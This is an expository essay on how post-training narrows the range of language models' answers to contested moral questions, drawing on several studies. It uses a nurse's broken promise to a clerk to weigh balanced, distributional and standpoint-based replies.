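Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers, so a single reply about the nurse would set out both views. A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever viewpoint the user specifies, such as the clerk's. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does, so if 55% of that population said "betrayal", about 55 of 100 replies would too. Training might damage one of these abilities without affecting the others.

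In 2024, most of the evidence was about how often models gave each answer. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after post-training on questions from international surveys, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of proportions are identical. After post-training, the distance between the model's answers and those of American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The distance between American and Japanese respondents was 0.26. They presented these results as initial support for the hypothesis that post-training can move models' answers further from people's, and later studies have mostly supported it.

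Jang and colleagues tested one model, OLMo-2, at each stage of its training. They told it to choose among options in given proportions, such as 70–30, and measured how far its choices strayed from those proportions. The average distance was 0.24 before post-training, then 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after its three stages. Longer training alone doesn't seem to explain the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on ordinary text and code did slightly better than the original, while the version trained to follow instructions did far worse.

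Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the meanings of 16 written replies to each request in two versions of a newer model, Olmo 3. Its developers had trained both versions with the same sequence of methods but on different data. After the first stage, the replies' variety had fallen by 62% in the version that learned from reasoning examples by only two other models, and by 38% in the version that learned from a broader mix. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter as well as the method.

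On requests about contested topics, the version with two teachers lost 78% of its variety. Its replies still contradicted one another more than they implied one another, so it had not settled on a single position. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether those contradictions express different viewpoints or plain inconsistency. They also found that, on one set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop in variety came from less variety among correct programs. The rest came from fewer wrong programs, which is an improvement. The same calculation isn't possible for the nurse's case, because nobody has an answer key for it.

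Narrowing also appears across models from different companies. Where people split evenly over what to advise, Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply from each of ten models from different families, and on average at least 83% of the ten recommended the same action. Among ten people drawn at random from an evenly divided population, an average of about 62% would agree. The models were told to recommend only one action, which explains why each picked a side but not why most picked the same one. Shared training could explain that agreement just as well as suppression could.

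*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared Llama 2's replies to questions with conflicting evidence before and after post-training. Before post-training, most replies argued for "yes" or "no". Afterwards, many more presented both sides, although the replies were also more alike. Counting verdicts would show a loss of variety, but a user who asks once would learn more about the dispute from the later model. This is the best evidence against the idea that post-training simply suppresses disagreement, though Llama 2 is an old model and the benefit would not show in one-word answers.

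Dierking and colleagues tested whether users can still get the opposing view by asking for it after a model has been trained to favor one view. They trained three models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1, on everyday decisions that set one cultural value against another, such as individual choice against the wishes of the group, and rewarded one side in each run. The models soon chose that side by default, even on topics missing from their training. This happened in every training set-up, including some that reversed the preferred answer on 45% of the questions.

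More surprisingly, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Dierking and colleagues considered whether the models were refusing to give the answer that fit the requested view or could no longer recognise it, and found that they mostly failed to recognise it. By the end of training, Llama 3.1 could hardly ever match both answers to their viewpoints. A little extra training on matching alone raised its success at both matching and taking the requested side from near zero to above 90%, and it largely kept its one-sided default. Similar wording in the two tasks' instructions may account for some of the recovery. Some models could still argue for the untrained side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from a list.

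A model may do poorly on the verdict-and-split test because post-training weakened its ability to predict disagreement. For example, a model that estimates that 95 of 100 people would call the nurse's act a betrayal, when people are in fact divided, may have given a better estimate before post-training. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that post-training improved models' predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them where people are divided. When a model's estimate is poor, the researcher should therefore also test the version from before post-training, if its developer has released it.

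The problem may be growing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict what people do in hundreds of psychological experiments with more than 200,000 participants. Post-trained models did worse than the base models they were built from in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The gap is still small, and most of the tasks had nothing to do with morality. Post-training also does not always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can also vary more than the people they should match, and that training on suitable examples can correct either error.

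### What restoring the disagreement would cost

Much of the variety in human responses is not worth restoring. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model replies to 1,280 people who had asked for advice on Reddit. One model classified 46% of the human replies as constructively supportive and the rest as blunt, practical, indulgent or cynical. The supportive share was between 91% and 99.8% for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

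Kumar and colleagues then trained a smaller model to imitate the human replies. This restored variety, but much of the new bluntness was contempt. When 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the replies, they placed the imitations above the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time, whether judging what the person would want to hear or what would help in the long run. The study is more about how advice is given than about its verdicts, but anyone who wants models to reproduce human disagreement about betrayal still has to decide how to handle the contempt that comes with it.

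Users also often need a decision. Suppose the dismissed clerk is wondering whether to speak to the nurse again, and asks a chatbot whether she betrayed him. The model could answer in at least three ways.

The model could give both verdicts and explain that the nurse broke a promise the clerk had relied on, but that perhaps no promise can require someone to hide deaths. The clerk would learn why a mutual friend defends her, and could decide for himself. But the reply would be longer and leave him without an answer. Giving both verdicts equal space can also suggest that they have equal support. Sorensen and colleagues warn of this false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. A balanced reply would be absurd if the nurse had sold the clerk's name. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present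 several defensible perspectives, but a model also has to learn when to do so. When Dickerson and colleagues trained models on people's decisions about who should get a kidney, the models expressed more indecision, but not reliably in the cases where people did.

Another reply would estimate that about 55 of 100 adults would call it a betrayal. The clerk would learn from this short reply that he isn't being unreasonable, but it would give him no reason to take either side, and the number might be wrong. Ni and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length on problems with a single right answer were usually worse than comparable ordinary models at estimating how annotators had split on the most divisive items. They studied hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies, so the result may not apply to betrayal. But it suggests that a more capable reasoner won't necessarily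 give the clerk a better estimate.

The model could also answer from a stated standpoint. It might tell the clerk that if a promise still counts when there is good reason to break it, the nurse betrayed him, and that people who think such a promise lapses would disagree. The clerk then gets an answer along with the assumption behind it, which he can reject. But when thousands of people ask similar questions and all hear the same standpoint first, many will probably remember the verdict and forget the condition.

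Developers could instead change how often a model takes each side. Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target mix of viewpoints and penalising the model during training for straying from it. If ordinary training would produce a 98–2 split and the target is 55–45, weighting the two splits equally in their formula produces about 89–11. In practice, their method measures the mix across all relevant requests together. A model could therefore meet a target of 55% "betrayal" by giving a firm, one-sided verdict on every case, as long as 55% of the verdicts were "betrayal". The clerk, who reads only one reply, would be no more likely to hear the other view. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains models to match the variety of answers to many different tasks, and in most cases produced better-calibrated probabilities than the usual post-training. But it also changes the mix of answers across many replies,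 not whether a single reply includes both views.

For the clerk, a stated standpoint with the main opposing reason seems best. It takes about two sentences, needs no uncertain number, and includes the disagreement. Someone drafting a hospital's policy on confidential reports has more time and must answer to more people, so both arguments in full would be more useful.
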